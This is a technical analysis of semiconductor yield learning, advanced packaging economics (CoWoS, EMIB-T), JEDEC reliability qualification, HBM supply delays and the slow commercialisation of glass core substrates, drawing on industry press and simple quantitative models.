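A new recipe that adds three points could easily appear to add nothing. To cut the error to 1.5 points, the engineers would need about 90 wafers in each group, or 180 in all. Bohn found that this problem was common. After the first year of production, most improvements were worth between 0.5 and 3%, and at four of the five plants he studied, engineers had more than a one in five chance of overlooking a gain of 3%.

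A 180-wafer trial uses less than three days of wafer starts for a product that starts 500 wafers a week, a typical volume in Bohn's account. Xilinx, the only early customer for CoWoS, ordered 50 wafers a month, so the same trial would have used more than three months of its orders.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes rising yield to deliberate work by engineers and finds that some of what they learn is lost when a process moves to another factory. TSMC puts more weight on volume and on the variety of products that share a process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. The two views are compatible, since more wafers give engineers more evidence, but engineers still have to act on it to raise yield.

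### Measured learning rates

Chipmakers rarely publish yields, so Leachman and Berglund's survey is unusually useful. They adjusted each company's figures to a die of 0.5 cm² and measured how fast the yield loss (the share of dies that failed) fell. The last two columns show the time from the first wafer started by any of the five companies to the first time one of them reached a given yield.

| Generation | Monthly fall in yield loss: average (best) | Time to halve the loss: average (best) | Months to 50% yield | Months to 80% yield |
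|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 4.4% (7.7%) | 15 months (9) | 16 | 55 |
| 250 nm | 4.0% (4.8%) | 17 months (14) | 22 | 61 |
| 180 nm | 6.5% (12.0%) | 10 months (5) | 24 | 36 |

Only the best result in the table is faster than one halving every six months. When losses are small, they are roughly proportional to defect density, so these rates give a rough idea of how long a fivefold fall in density would take. It would take 14 months at one halving every six months, but two to just over three years at the average rates. The data are more than 20 years old and come from ordinary silicon processes, but a forecaster who assumes a halving every six months is assuming that the factory will perform very well.

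Recent figures for Intel's 18A process are consistent with this. In *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*, Sell put its defect density below 0.40 per square centimeter in 2024. TechSpot cites an analyst firm's view that it had probably fallen to the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 range by mid-2026. If so, the density halved twice in a little under two years, or about once every 11 months.

Intel hopes to go faster with its next process, 14A. Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* gives a reported defect density of 0.5 in June 2026 and a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. To meet that target, density would have to halve every three and a half to six months. Intel's finance chief said in August that defects were falling at the fastest pace since the 22 nm generation. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026)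 relays cautions that Intel may not count defects as it did 16 years ago and that defect density does not translate directly into yield.

Statements about yield can be even harder to interpret. TrendForce's *Intel's Two-Front Push* (2025) reports that 18A yields were climbing by 7% a month. If that means 7% of the current yield, yield doubles in about ten months. If it means seven percentage points, yield could rise from 10% to 80% in the same time.

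### Why a new material takes longer

Engineers have fewer wafers to learn from when a material is new. One silicon carbide boule provides 25 to 35 wafers, so a trial with 180 wafers would use six to eight boules. The line also runs fewer designs, because few customers order the first products. TSMC counts a variety of designs as one of its two main sources of improvement.

The defects are also unfamiliar, as they were when Intel replaced its gate insulator. CoWoS used ordinary silicon, but TSMC had to make the interposer very thin, and *Behind CoWoS (part 1)* (Ho, 2026) describes a crisis in which the yield was 0%. Inspection methods can make unfamiliar defects a worse problem. The factories in Leachman's survey concentrated on problems they could confirm physically, and their tools found particles more easily than other faults. One company told him, "We work on the problems that we can see."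 A new material may fail in ways those tools were not designed to detect, such as a crack below the surface.

Yield can rise quickly for a new transistor design made from familiar materials. TSMC's 2 nm process replaced the FinFET, but two quarters before mass production it had fewer defects than the 7, 5 and 3 nm processes had at the same stage. TSMC had long experience with silicon wafers, and more customers had submitted designs than for earlier generations.

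Chipmakers have good reason to avoid anything that slows yield learning. Weber (2002) built a numerical model of a chip factory's profits in *Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing* and found that the speed of yield learning affected profits more than any other factor, including an earlier ramp or extra capacity.

### Why packaging has to work almost every time

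An accelerator package joins its parts with a very large number of tiny connections. Suppose there are 100,000, each fails independently with probability f, and a single failure ruins the package. For 99% of packages to work,

(1 − f)^100,000 = 0.99, so f ≈ 0.0000001,

or one failure in ten million connections. If one in a million failed, package yield would drop to about 90%.

The assumed 100,000 connections is a modest number. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year* gives a spacing of 45 micrometres between connections for EMIB-T, Intel's newest packaging for accelerators. At that spacing, 100,000 connections fit in about 2 cm², a quarter of the area of one Rubin die. Intel plans to reduce the spacing to 25 micrometres, which would fit 3.2 times as many connections in the same area. Designers relax the requirement by duplicating power connections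 and adding spare signal lines. Failures also cluster, for example when a package warps and one corner lifts, so fewer packages fail than if the same number of bad connections were scattered at random.

Larger packages also need more parts. Rubin has two processor dies and eight memory stacks, so its packager has to attach ten parts. For 98.5% of packages to work, each attachment has to succeed about 99.85% of the time. TSMC's planned 14-reticle package has about 30 parts. At the same success rate per attachment, its yield would be 95.6%. TSMC therefore has to attach each part more reliably to keep package yield from falling.

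### What a failed package costs

A bad die on a wafer costs its maker a small piece of processed silicon. By the time a package fails, the packager has attached processor dies and memory that had already passed their tests, and it usually can't recover them. If those parts are worth V and the assembly yield is Y, the value destroyed for each good package is

V × (1 − Y) / Y.

With parts worth $5,000, the loss per good package is $76 at a yield of 98.5% and $556 at 90%, so the drop in yield adds about $480 to the cost of each good package. The $5,000 is an assumption, but reasonable for a current accelerator. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of all components in Nvidia's older H200 at $3,480, and the H200 has only half as much memory as Rubin. Memory now makes up nearly half the cost of such a package, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged CoWoS* (2026).

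TSMC says it is already at the upper end of this range. Chang and Chao report that in May 2026 an executive put the yield of the 5.5-reticle CoWoS package above 98%. In August, Jun He, the vice president in charge of packaging, said that several customers' AI products were consistently above 98% and some had reached 99%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). At those yields, failed packages destroy only $50 to $100 worth of parts for each good package.

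Both figures come from TSMC, which has an interest in looking reliable, and neither report explains which failures TSMC counts. But Epoch AI also assumes 95 to 99% for the older form of CoWoS, which uses a full silicon interposer. It uses lower figures for CoWoS-L, which had a difficult start with Nvidia's Blackwell. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research seems more pessimistic in Design & Reuse's *TSMC’s HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say*, where he lists yield risk and high scrap costs among the drawbacks of CoWoS. High scrap costs are compatible with TSMC's figures, because even at a yield of 98%, a company that ships a million packages destroys parts worth about $100 million.

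### The yield at which a better material is worth using

A new packaging material can be worth using at a lower yield than the old one if it makes the package cheaper or better. Let c be the cost of packaging one set of parts. Each good package then costs (V + c)/Y. If the new material makes a working package worth B dollars more to the buyer, it pays when

Y₁ ≥ (V + c₁) / [(V + c₀)/Y₀ + B],

where 0 marks the existing package and 1 the new one.

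EMIB-T is a real example. Bernstein's analysts, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimate that CoWoS costs $900 to $1,000 for an accelerator like Rubin and EMIB a few hundred dollars. If CoWoS costs $950 and EMIB-T $300, each package holds $5,000 of parts, CoWoS yields 98.5%, and buyers value the two packages equally, EMIB-T breaks even at a yield of about 88%. Press reports put its assembly yield at about 90%, although UDN's *英特爾先進製程進化 成本比台積電CoWoS低50%* notes that Intel does not publish yields. At 90%, losses from broken packages would cut the $650 saving to about $150. UDN also relays a claim that EMIB-T costs half as much as CoWoS. If so, the break-even yield is 91%, slightly above the reported yield.

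EMIB-T has another yield problem, in the substrate that contains its silicon bridges. ETtoday's *台積電有威脅了？傳英特爾先進封裝「良率飆90％」只剩1關卡* (2026) cites a leaker who puts the substrate's yield at only 50%. Although this is far below 90%, a maker that finds the faults before assembly loses only the substrate. If a substrate costs $200 to make, a 50% yield raises the cost of each good one to $400. Each fault found after assembly would cost more than $5,000. The low yield still limits how many substrates Intel can get, and DIGITIMES reports that Google is considering CoWoS as a backup for a processor due in late 2027.

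The break-even yield also depends on what is in short supply. The formula above assumes that a packager can replace the parts it destroys. If memory is scarce, it can't, and each failure costs the sale of a whole accelerator. Suppose that an accelerator sells for P = $30,000. The new material then pays when

Y₁ ≥ (Y₀P + c₁ − c₀) / (P + B).

The table compares the two situations for a material that adds $200 to the cost of packaging.

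| Extra value of a working package | Break-even yield if parts are easy to replace | Break-even yield if memory is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 94% | 97.5% |
| $1,000 | 87% | 96% |
| $3,000 | 68% | 90% |

A memory shortage therefore makes it harder for a new material to enter production. Even a material that raised an accelerator's value by a tenth would need a yield of 90%.

A shortage of packaging has the opposite effect. If a company has dies and memory but cannot get enough CoWoS, each working package made another way is an extra sale. EMIB-T would then cover its $5,300 of parts and packaging at a yield of only 18%. UDN describes EMIB-T as taking orders that TSMC has no room for, so Intel could win business even if its costs are no better. That may not last, since He said in August that TSMC was very close to meeting demand for CoWoS and named memory and substrates as the bottlenecks.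 If memory is scarce and there is enough CoWoS, EMIB-T would need a yield of 96%.

### How long packaging yield takes to rise

To raise yield from 90% to 98.5%, a packager has to cut its failure rate from 10% to 1.5%, which means halving it about 2.7 times. At the average rates in Leachman's survey, that takes 28 to 46 months, and at the best rate about 15. If parts are easy to replace, a material worth $500 more breaks even at a yield of 94%, which would take 4 to 12 months to reach, depending on the rate.

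Packaging engineers may be able to work faster than these rates suggest, because they get results sooner, after about eight weeks. TSMC says it has cut the time it takes to develop each CoWoS generation from about two years to one, partly by bringing in suppliers earlier. By then it had been running the process for more than a decade. TSMC's Jun He warned that buying from several suppliers to get around shortages makes even this process harder to control, because their materials differ in stiffness and in how they respond to heat.

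## Customer qualification and the decision to switch

Customers have to approve a packaging line's parts before the parts can ship, even if the line has a high yield. Customers need to know how many parts will still work after years in a hot server, and they have to plan a whole product around the answer.

### From the material to the finished accelerator

Qualification starts with the material, which the chipmaker approves only after the supplier shows that every delivery has the same composition, thickness and thermal expansion. The chipmaker then qualifies its process. Engineers add test structures to wafers and apply high currents and voltages to these structures to learn how quickly the wiring and insulation wear out.

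The package comes next. *なぜ巨大チップは歪んで壊れるのか？* (Ohara, 2026) describes how SK hynix tested its HBM4 package. Engineers built stacks of 12 memory dies with an electrical path running through the layers, and used ultrasound to check the joints for gaps. They then exposed the stacks to heat, humidity and repeated temperature changes. The path's resistance hardly changed, which showed that the solder joints had survived.

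Finally, the customer tests the part in its own product. A memory stack that works alone may still fail beside a processor that heats it.

### The standard tests and how long they take

JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), which JEDEC revised in 2022, sets out a baseline of tests for chips in commercial equipment. The main ones for an accelerator are:

| Test | Conditions | Length | Damage it speeds up |
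|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature operation | Chip running at 125 °C or more | 1,000 hours | Wear in transistors and wiring |
| Heat and humidity | 85 °C and 85% humidity, power on | 1,000 hours | Corrosion |
| Faster heat and humidity | 110 °C or 130 °C, 85% humidity | 264 or 96 hours | Corrosion |
| Temperature cycling | 0 to 100 °C and back | 2,300 cycles | Cracked joints, separating layers |
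| High-temperature storage | 150 °C, power off | 1,000 hours | Slow chemical changes |

The maker tests high-temperature operation on 77 parts from each of three production lots, or 231 in all, and none may fail. If 1% of parts were defective, the chance of finding none in 231 would be 0.99²³¹, or about 10%. A pass therefore gives 90% confidence that the defect rate is below 1%. If each accelerator contains $5,000 of components, the samples would cost about $1.2 million. JEDEC lets makers of a single expensive product test a third as many, but passing with 77 parts gives 90% confidence only that the defect rate is below 3%.

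Engineers use the Arrhenius equation to convert test hours into years of use. Heat speeds up ageing by a factor of

exp[(E / k_B) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

where E is the energy needed to set off the failure, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. In JEDEC's example, E is 0.7 electronvolts and the chip normally runs at 55 °C. The factor is then about 79, and 1,000 hours at 125 °C represents nine years. A busy accelerator may run much hotter. At 85 °C the factor falls to about 10, so the same test represents little more than a year. Makers can add to the stress by raising the voltage, but a pass at 1,000 hours does not by itself show that an accelerator will last five years.

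JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* describes a shorter version of the humidity test. It treats 96 hours at 130 °C as equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C, provided the part absorbs all the moisture it can within a day. For packages mounted on solder balls, JEDEC suggests 264 hours at 110 °C instead.

In temperature cycling, JEDEC assumes that the damage to a solder joint grows with the square of the temperature swing. The 2,300 cycles of 100 °C are therefore equivalent to

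2,300 × (100/40)² ≈ 14,400

swings of 40 °C. JEDEC's example of a server goes through only 44 such swings in 11 years. An accelerator that cooled by 40 °C between jobs eight times a day would go through 14,400 in just under five years.

A thousand hours of testing takes about six weeks, and 2,300 cycles take about seven weeks if the test chamber completes two an hour. Makers can run the tests side by side, so a full set takes about two months if every part passes.

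A failed qualification test adds more time than the tests themselves take. Suppose engineers need two weeks to find the cause, eight to package new samples and seven to repeat the tests. That adds about four months, or about seven if they also need new dies that take 12 weeks to make.

### Why a change restarts some of the tests

An approved part can need new tests after a change, because the change may introduce a weakness that the earlier samples did not have. For a new substrate material, JEDEC recommends two tests and lists four more to consider. For a new wafer diameter, it recommends seven and lists six more to consider. A larger package also needs requalification, but a smaller one in an approved family may not. Accelerator packages keep growing, so their makers repeat some of this testing in most generations.

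The samples have to come from the site and process that will make the final product. If TSMC qualified CoPoS on its pilot line at VisEra and then moved production to Chiayi, the new site would need its own tests.

An unfamiliar material may fail in ways that the standard tests do not cover. JEDEC warns against applying these tests indiscriminately and tells makers to study any new kind of failure first. As a result, the tests can differ from customer to customer. Lee of the news agency Newspim reports that the Korean testing company QRT has found this with glass substrates.

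### The cost of missing a generation

Designers have to choose an accelerator's package well before launch, because the bumps on the die must line up with the wiring below. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that Google had chosen Intel's EMIB-T packaging for its next TPU. Customers have completed their first tape-outs, the finished designs that go to the factory, according to Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T*. Intel also lists more than 20 EMIB test designs for 2026. UDN's *英特爾 EMIB-T 量產推進 業界看有利台積電先進製程放量* forecasts that accelerators with EMIB-T will ship in volume between the second half of 2027 and 2028. On that schedule, at least a year will pass between the choice of package and volume production.

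Memory makers work to a similar schedule. A source told DIGITIMES that JEDEC usually settles key standards 12 to 18 months before commercial production. SK hynix cannot add its new HBM cooling method to any generation already in design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

Suppose a company chooses its packages once a year and ships them in volume 12 to 18 months later. A material that becomes ready at a random time waits six months on average for the next decision, so it takes about 18 to 24 months to reach volume. If the material is ready three months late, there is a one in four chance that it misses a decision and is delayed by a year. Otherwise, the volume date doesn't change. This may be why forecast dates often stay the same for a long time and then move by a year.

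The wait can be longer if a company uses the same type of package for two products in a row. TrendForce reported in April 2026 that Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, would keep CoWoS-L and two processor dies. A new interposer material that missed Rubin may therefore have to wait for the generation after Rubin Ultra.

Customers can also change their requirements late. Nvidia raised its performance requirement for HBM4, and Tom's Hardware reported that suppliers had to redesign their dies to meet it.

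### Samsung's HBM3E and Nvidia

Samsung finished developing a 12-die version of HBM3E in February 2024. Nvidia approved it 19 months later, in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification*. Neither company published the test results, so the details come from the press.

TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA’s 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025) relayed reports that the bare dies passed in May 2025 but the full package still had to be tested. Samsung failed its third attempt in June and planned a fourth for September, which it passed. Four attempts in 19 months is about one every five months, consistent with the four to seven months estimated above for a failed round. RCR Wireless' *Samsung secures Nvidia approval for HBM3E chips* mentions earlier problems with performance and heat.

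Samsung was already selling HBM3E to AMD and Broadcom while it was failing Nvidia's tests, so a report that a part "is qualified" means little unless it names the customer.

By the time Samsung passed qualification, Nvidia already had two suppliers, SK hynix and Micron, so Samsung could expect only small orders at first. In the same month, SK hynix announced that it had finished developing HBM4, the next generation, which would soon replace the product Samsung had just got approved.

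The delay did not recur with HBM4. TrendForce reports that Samsung sent out samples in the second quarter of 2025 and then worked on a revised version for Nvidia. Samsung announced volume sales with its results for the first quarter of 2026, about a year after it sent the samples.

### The fault in Blackwell

Nvidia, the customer in Blackwell's case, had already committed its main product to a new package when a fault appeared. It presented Blackwell in March 2024 and at first planned to ship it in the second quarter, according to TechCentral. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges connect the dies.

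Nvidia's Blackwell package reportedly warped because the processor dies, the silicon bridges, the organic interposer around them and the substrate all expand by different amounts when they warm up (Patel, Chu and Nishball, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, August 2024). *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* also relayed rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, the top metal layers of the processor die and its bumps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* points out that nobody had officially confirmed the warping.

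Nvidia confirmed part of the account. On 28 August it said it had changed the GPU's mask, the pattern a lithography machine uses to print a layer, to improve yield (Fortune, 2024). In October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chip had worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low, which he called "100% Nvidia's fault".

Nvidia's Blackwell delay was short compared with Samsung's. CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* put it at three months or more, and TechPowerUp relayed a report that mass production of the corrected chip began in late October. According to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, the date for the largest servers moved from early November to January, then forward to the first week of December. Buyers of those servers would have seen a delay of only about a month.

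Nvidia could recover quickly in part because changing the top metal layers doesn't alter the transistors underneath. It also had a fallback, a smaller Blackwell with one processor die that could use the older CoWoS-S. Since TSMC and Nvidia had planned for over a million chips a quarter, both had strong reasons to put their best engineers on the problem. Nvidia had less reason to hurry over Samsung's memory because it could buy from two other companies.

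The Blackwell case also shows that customers can receive working samples of a chip whose yield is too low for volume production. Nvidia shipped samples in the same quarter it changed the mask, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*. Before the fault became public, TrendForce had warned that validating CoWoS-L would take time, and had expected significant volumes only in the fourth quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025.

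### When the old method keeps improving

A material can pass every test and still find no buyer, because the one it would replace has improved in the meantime. Suppose a new material is 30% better than the old one when its supplier first shows it. If the old one improves by 10% a year and the new one needs three years to qualify, its remaining advantage is

1.30 / 1.10³ ≈ 0.98.

Unless the new material has improved too, it is now slightly worse than the old one.

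Hybrid bonding in HBM is a good example. It replaces the tiny solder bumps that join each memory die to the next. The maker polishes both dies almost perfectly flat, presses them together and heats them to 200 to 300 °C, until the copper pads on each side expand and join. Without bumps, the stack is thinner and loses heat more easily. The method already works in volume for AMD and Intel processors (Tom's Hardware, *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026*), but it requires surfaces that vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres.

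Memory makers expected to need hybrid bonding because taller stacks would not fit under JEDEC's height limit, which was 720 micrometres up to HBM3E. TechPowerUp's *JEDEC Agrees to Relax HBM4 Package Thickness* (2024) relayed a report in March that the companies involved had settled on 775 micrometres for HBM4. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) says JEDEC is now discussing 900 to 1,000 micrometres for later generations. The table divides each limit by the number of memory dies, ignoring the base die.

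| Stack | Height limit | Height available per memory die |
|---|---|---|
| 12 dies, HBM3E | 720 µm | 60 µm |
| 16 dies, if the limit had not changed | 720 µm | 45 µm |
| 16 dies, HBM4 | 775 µm | 48 µm |
| 20 dies, at the HBM4 limit | 775 µm | 39 µm |
| 20 dies, lower figure under discussion | 900 µm | 45 µm |
| 20 dies, upper figure under discussion | 1,000 µm | 50 µm |

At 1,000 micrometres, a stack of 20 dies would have more room per die than HBM4 has with 16, so height alone would no longer force manufacturers to give up bumps. However, SK hynix's Jaesik Lee explained at a conference in August 2026 that processor wafers are also 775 micrometres thick, so a taller memory stack would stick up above the processor and get in the way of the cooling plate.

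Hybrid bonding has slipped by at least two generations. In May 2025, Samsung publicly committed to using it in HBM4, but Samsung and SK hynix both stayed with bumps. By July 2026, forecasts had moved to the 16-die version of HBM4E, the next generation. In August, Lee said SK hynix did not expect it to be ready until HBM5 at the earliest. Four days later, Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reported that process control and cost could delay it further.

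Demand for hybrid bonding has weakened as well. TrendForce reports that customers such as Nvidia are in no hurry for 16-die stacks and that Samsung and SK hynix are testing other ways to remove heat. Memory makers may still need hybrid bonding later, when dies need more connections between them than bumps can provide.

### CoWoS-L against EMIB-T

EMIB-T also has to compete with CoWoS-L, an established method that is still improving. According to UDN's *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*, TrendForce judged in September 2026 that CoWoS-L would remain the main package for AI chips until 2028 because it is more mature and has better yields. Nvidia and AMD already use CoWoS-L. Meta is adopting it for an accelerator in 2026, and TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to follow in 2027. TrendForce also expects Google to adopt EMIB-T in 2027 and says Amazon is testing EMIB.

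Intel's EMIB-T should be cheaper than CoWoS-L, but its substrate wiring is less dense, which limits performance. EMIB has been in production since 2017, but the "T" version adds vertical connections through the bridges to deliver power. TrendForce noted in August that nobody had fully validated EMIB-T's performance and reliability at scale.

Package size was one of EMIB-T's advantages in 2026, when Intel offered packages of more than 8 reticles and TSMC was producing packages of 5.5. Intel plans to reach just over 12 by 2028, but TSMC plans 14 in 2028 or 2029, so EMIB-T could lose this lead soon after it reaches volume production.

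TrendForce's judgement seems sound, given how many companies have already designed products around CoWoS-L, but it does not rule out production-scale use of EMIB-T. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) gives that figure for 2028. If TSMC has capacity for 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month by then, it could package about 16 million accelerators a year with interposers 90 mm square, or 31 million with interposers of today's size, 5.5 reticles. Google's three million TPUs would be 9 to 16% of the combined TSMC and Google total, close to or above the 10% threshold.

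### What makes customers switch sooner

Intel has this opportunity mainly because CoWoS is in short supply. James reports that it is sold out through 2027, so a customer that insists on it may have to ship fewer accelerators.

Some customers want a second source even when supply is adequate, because it protects them if the first has a fault or raises its prices. But a die designed for EMIB-T, which has fine bumps only above its bridges and coarser ones elsewhere, can't simply move to CoWoS-L. A customer that wants both has to pay for two package designs and qualify each, which is expensive.

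Prepayment can save time by letting a supplier order tools before qualification is complete. A new packaging line takes about 17 to 19 months from order to production. If qualification takes a year, ordering the tools at the start instead of the end could bring volume production forward by up to a year, but the customer shares the loss if the part fails. A firm booking has a similar effect because it makes the supplier more willing to spend its own money. Intel plans to invest about $2.7 billion in 2027 and 2028 to expand EMIB and its die-stacking method in Malaysia, according to 世界新聞網's *英特爾先進封裝報捷 完成首家客戶的設計定案 助明年擴產*.

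Customers face the strongest pressure to switch when the old material can't make the product at all. Patel and colleagues put the practical limit of CoWoS-S at about 3.5 reticles, because thin silicon is brittle and larger interposers are hard to handle. Nvidia accepted the risks of CoWoS-L because it wanted packages that would exceed that limit. Because the limit comes from the brittleness of silicon, the industry couldn't relax it by agreement, as JEDEC's members could with the height limit for HBM.

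Even then, a designer can choose a smaller product. Rumours suggested that Rubin Ultra would have four processor dies in one package of 7.5 to 8 reticles, but TrendForce relayed a report that Nvidia had kept to two dies because the larger package would have lowered yield and raised costs.

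## Glass core substrates, from first announcement to qualification

Package substrates may be approaching a limit like the one that made Nvidia give up CoWoS-S, because a resin core warps more as the package grows. In September 2023 Intel announced a working glass-core substrate and said it was on track to bring the technology to market in the second half of the decade. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined* found no commercial product that used one. Tom's Hardware puts Intel's first use of glass at around 2030, so some machine-written web pages are almost certainly wrong to say that Intel's Clearwater Forest server processor already ships on glass.

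### How makers build a glass core

Makers start with sheets of glass about 0.7 to 1.4 mm thick. In each sheet they make thousands of tiny holes, called through-glass vias, which later carry power and signals between the two faces. Drilling can crack the glass, so makers often use a laser to change the structure of the glass along a thin line, then an etching liquid that dissolves the changed glass much faster than the rest. The Korean company JWMT uses a version of this method, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Shifts Glass Substrate Project to Business Unit, Eyes 2027 Ramp-Up* (2026).

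*Glass Core Substrate Market and Development Trends* (2026), a study by the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, and the Tokyo consultancy GNC, gives the full sequence, which the table groups into six stages.

| Stage | What the maker does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Making the vias | Opens holes with a laser and an etching liquid | Microcracks around the holes |
| Filling them | Coats the holes with a thin metal seed layer, then fills them with copper by electroplating | Gaps in the copper, or copper that peels off the glass |
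| Polishing | Removes surplus copper and flattens both faces | Uneven surfaces |
| Adding wiring | Builds layers of insulating film and copper on both faces, one at a time | Stress that cracks the glass or separates the layers |
| Cutting | Divides the panel into substrates | Chips and cracks along the edges |
| Inspection | Looks for faults | Cracks that escape notice |

Cha Yong-ho, an analyst at LS Securities, toured a production line in 2024 and counted some 190 steps before inspection, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea's hidden AI race is made of glass* (2026). If each step succeeded 99.8% of the time, the share of panels to survive them all would be

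0.998¹⁹⁰ ≈ 68%.

To get 90% of panels through, each step would have to succeed about 99.945% of the time.

Narrow vias are especially hard to fill. Intel's slides *Glass Core Substrate* (2023) report filled vias about 20 times as deep as they are wide in a core 1 mm thick, which makes them about 50 micrometres wide. Tom's Hardware cites a 2025 demonstration of vias only 6 micrometres wide, with a depth more than 15 times their width. At 15 times, a via would be 90 micrometres deep, less than a tenth of the thickness of Intel's core.

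### Where the glass breaks

Intel's engineers first had to stop panels from breaking. In early testing, hundreds cracked every couple of days, according to Rahul Manepalli, an Intel vice president, in *Researchers show future AI chips could be built on glass* (Griffin, 2026). He says Intel now makes panels reliably. Tom's Hardware attributes the breakage to Absolics, a Korean-owned company with a glass substrate plant in Georgia, but Manepalli was describing Intel's work.

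A broken panel is costly because it holds many substrates. Several makers use 510 by 515 mm panels, each with room for 36 substrates the size of the 78 by 77 mm sample that Intel showed in January 2026.

TrendForce's *SKC Said to Speed Glass Substrate Mass Production by Year-End* (2026) describes small cracks, which the industry calls SeWaRe, as the biggest obstacle to mass production. They form mainly during drilling and cutting, and a crack that forms early can split the substrate much later, during testing or packaging.

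Whether a crack grows depends on its depth and on the stress in the glass. A shallow crack at an edge starts to grow at a depth of roughly

a = (1/π) × (K / 1.12σ)²,

where σ is the stress and K is the toughness of the glass, typically about 0.75 MPa·√m. Tom's Hardware reports that edge coatings have cut the measured stress from 95 to 49 megapascals. The critical depth then rises from about 16 micrometres to about 60, so the glass can survive cracks almost four times as deep. Japan's Shinko Electric reinforced the edges of its substrate with resin for the same reason. It showed a glass core with 11 wiring layers on each side in July, according to TrendForce's *Shinko Electric Advances 22-Layer Glass Substrates; Samsung Electronic Mechanics Faces Ramp-Up Uncertainty* (2026).

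Copper causes stress inside the core as well. It expands by about 17 parts per million per degree, and the glass by 3 to 10. If a core 1 mm thick warms by 200 °C, an unconstrained copper via would lengthen by 1.4 to 2.8 micrometres more than the glass around it. Lee reports that the testing company QRT looks for the resulting cracks and peeling by cutting through single vias with an ion beam and examining them under electron microscopes. Some customers send QRT new samples whenever they change their process.

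SEMI and GNC found that companies were fairly confident about supplying the glass and making the vias, but more worried about plating, wiring, cutting and inspection. Those closest to the finished package were the most cautious. Their caution deserves weight because cracks from earlier steps may first appear on their lines. *LG Innotek tackles glass substrate microcrack issue* (Wang, 2026) reports that LG Innotek, a Korean substrate maker, is applying AI it developed itself to microcracks.

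Reliable yield figures are scarce. A via yield of 60 to 70% circulates online, but it comes from a vendor's text, not a manufacturer's measurements. It might be the share of substrates without a bad via. If 65% of substrates with 10,000 vias each had no bad ones, only about one via in 23,000 would be failing. The figure can't be the share of individual vias that work, because a substrate with a third of its vias broken would be useless.

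The best first-hand evidence comes from SKC, the Korean materials group that owns Absolics. Its finance chief said on 28 October 2026 that Absolics aimed to reach the yield its customers require for qualification in the first half of 2027, and that mass production would need a higher yield (reported by 김 in *SKC, 유리기판 상용화 지연…내년 고객사 인증 수율 확보 목표*). He gave no percentages, but his statement implies that yield was still too low even for qualification.

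### What glass would improve

Glass is attractive mainly because it stays flat. Tom's Hardware says a glass core cuts warpage by about half compared with a resin one. Intel also claims 50% less distortion of the printed wiring pattern and room for 50% more die area in the same package, although it based some of its figures on projections for future products.

Intel's best-known claim is that glass allows ten times as many connections. In the slides, that figure refers to the number of vias in a given area, which rises with the inverse square of their spacing, so the vias need to be about 3.2 times closer together. Griffin's version, ten times as many connections per millimetre, is probably a loose account of the same claim, because it would mean a hundredfold increase in a given area if it held in both directions.

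Glass also loses less of a high-frequency signal. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at Georgia Tech sent 220 GHz signals through stacked glass with a loss of 0.3 decibels. Makers can put capacitors and other small parts inside the core, which SKC says could reduce package height from 3.9 to 1.8 mm.

Glass conducts heat poorly, but this is less of a drawback in a substrate, where it would replace a resin core that also conducts poorly, than in an interposer, where it would replace silicon. If a processor gives off 1 watt per square millimetre and a tenth of that flows down through a core 1 mm thick, the temperature difference across plain glass, with a conductivity of about 1 W/m·K, would be 100 °C. Copper vias covering 1% of the area would raise the average conductivity to about 5 W/m·K and reduce the difference to 20 °C.

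Glass may also move the strain to the solder joints between the substrate and the circuit board. A core that expands like silicon protects the joints above it, but the board below still expands by about 16 parts per million per degree. Across a substrate 100 mm wide, a core at 4 parts per million per degree would expand 0.12 mm less than the board if both warmed by 100 °C. *Glass-Core Packaging and Its Reliability*, an IEEE lecture by packaging engineer John Lau, covers the effect on these lower joints.

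### Absolics: a plant without an approved product

Absolics should have been first to market. SKC built Absolics's $600 million plant in Covington, Georgia, by 2024, and the US government awarded Absolics $75 million, plus $100 million for research with Georgia Tech. Absolics planned to start mass production in the first half of 2024, then moved the date to the end of 2025 and later to the end of 2026.

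SKC's date for mass-producing glass substrates became less certain during 2026. In May, press reports still expected production by the end of the year. By June, SKC had said in a filing that it could no longer give a date. In July, TrendForce's *SKC Reportedly Pushes Glass Substrate Mass Production to 2027* (2026) relayed a new one. Days later, SKC said that Absolics's samples were undergoing reliability tests in Taiwan and that results might come by the end of the year. In October, SKC pushed the expected results back to the first half of 2027 and again gave no production date.

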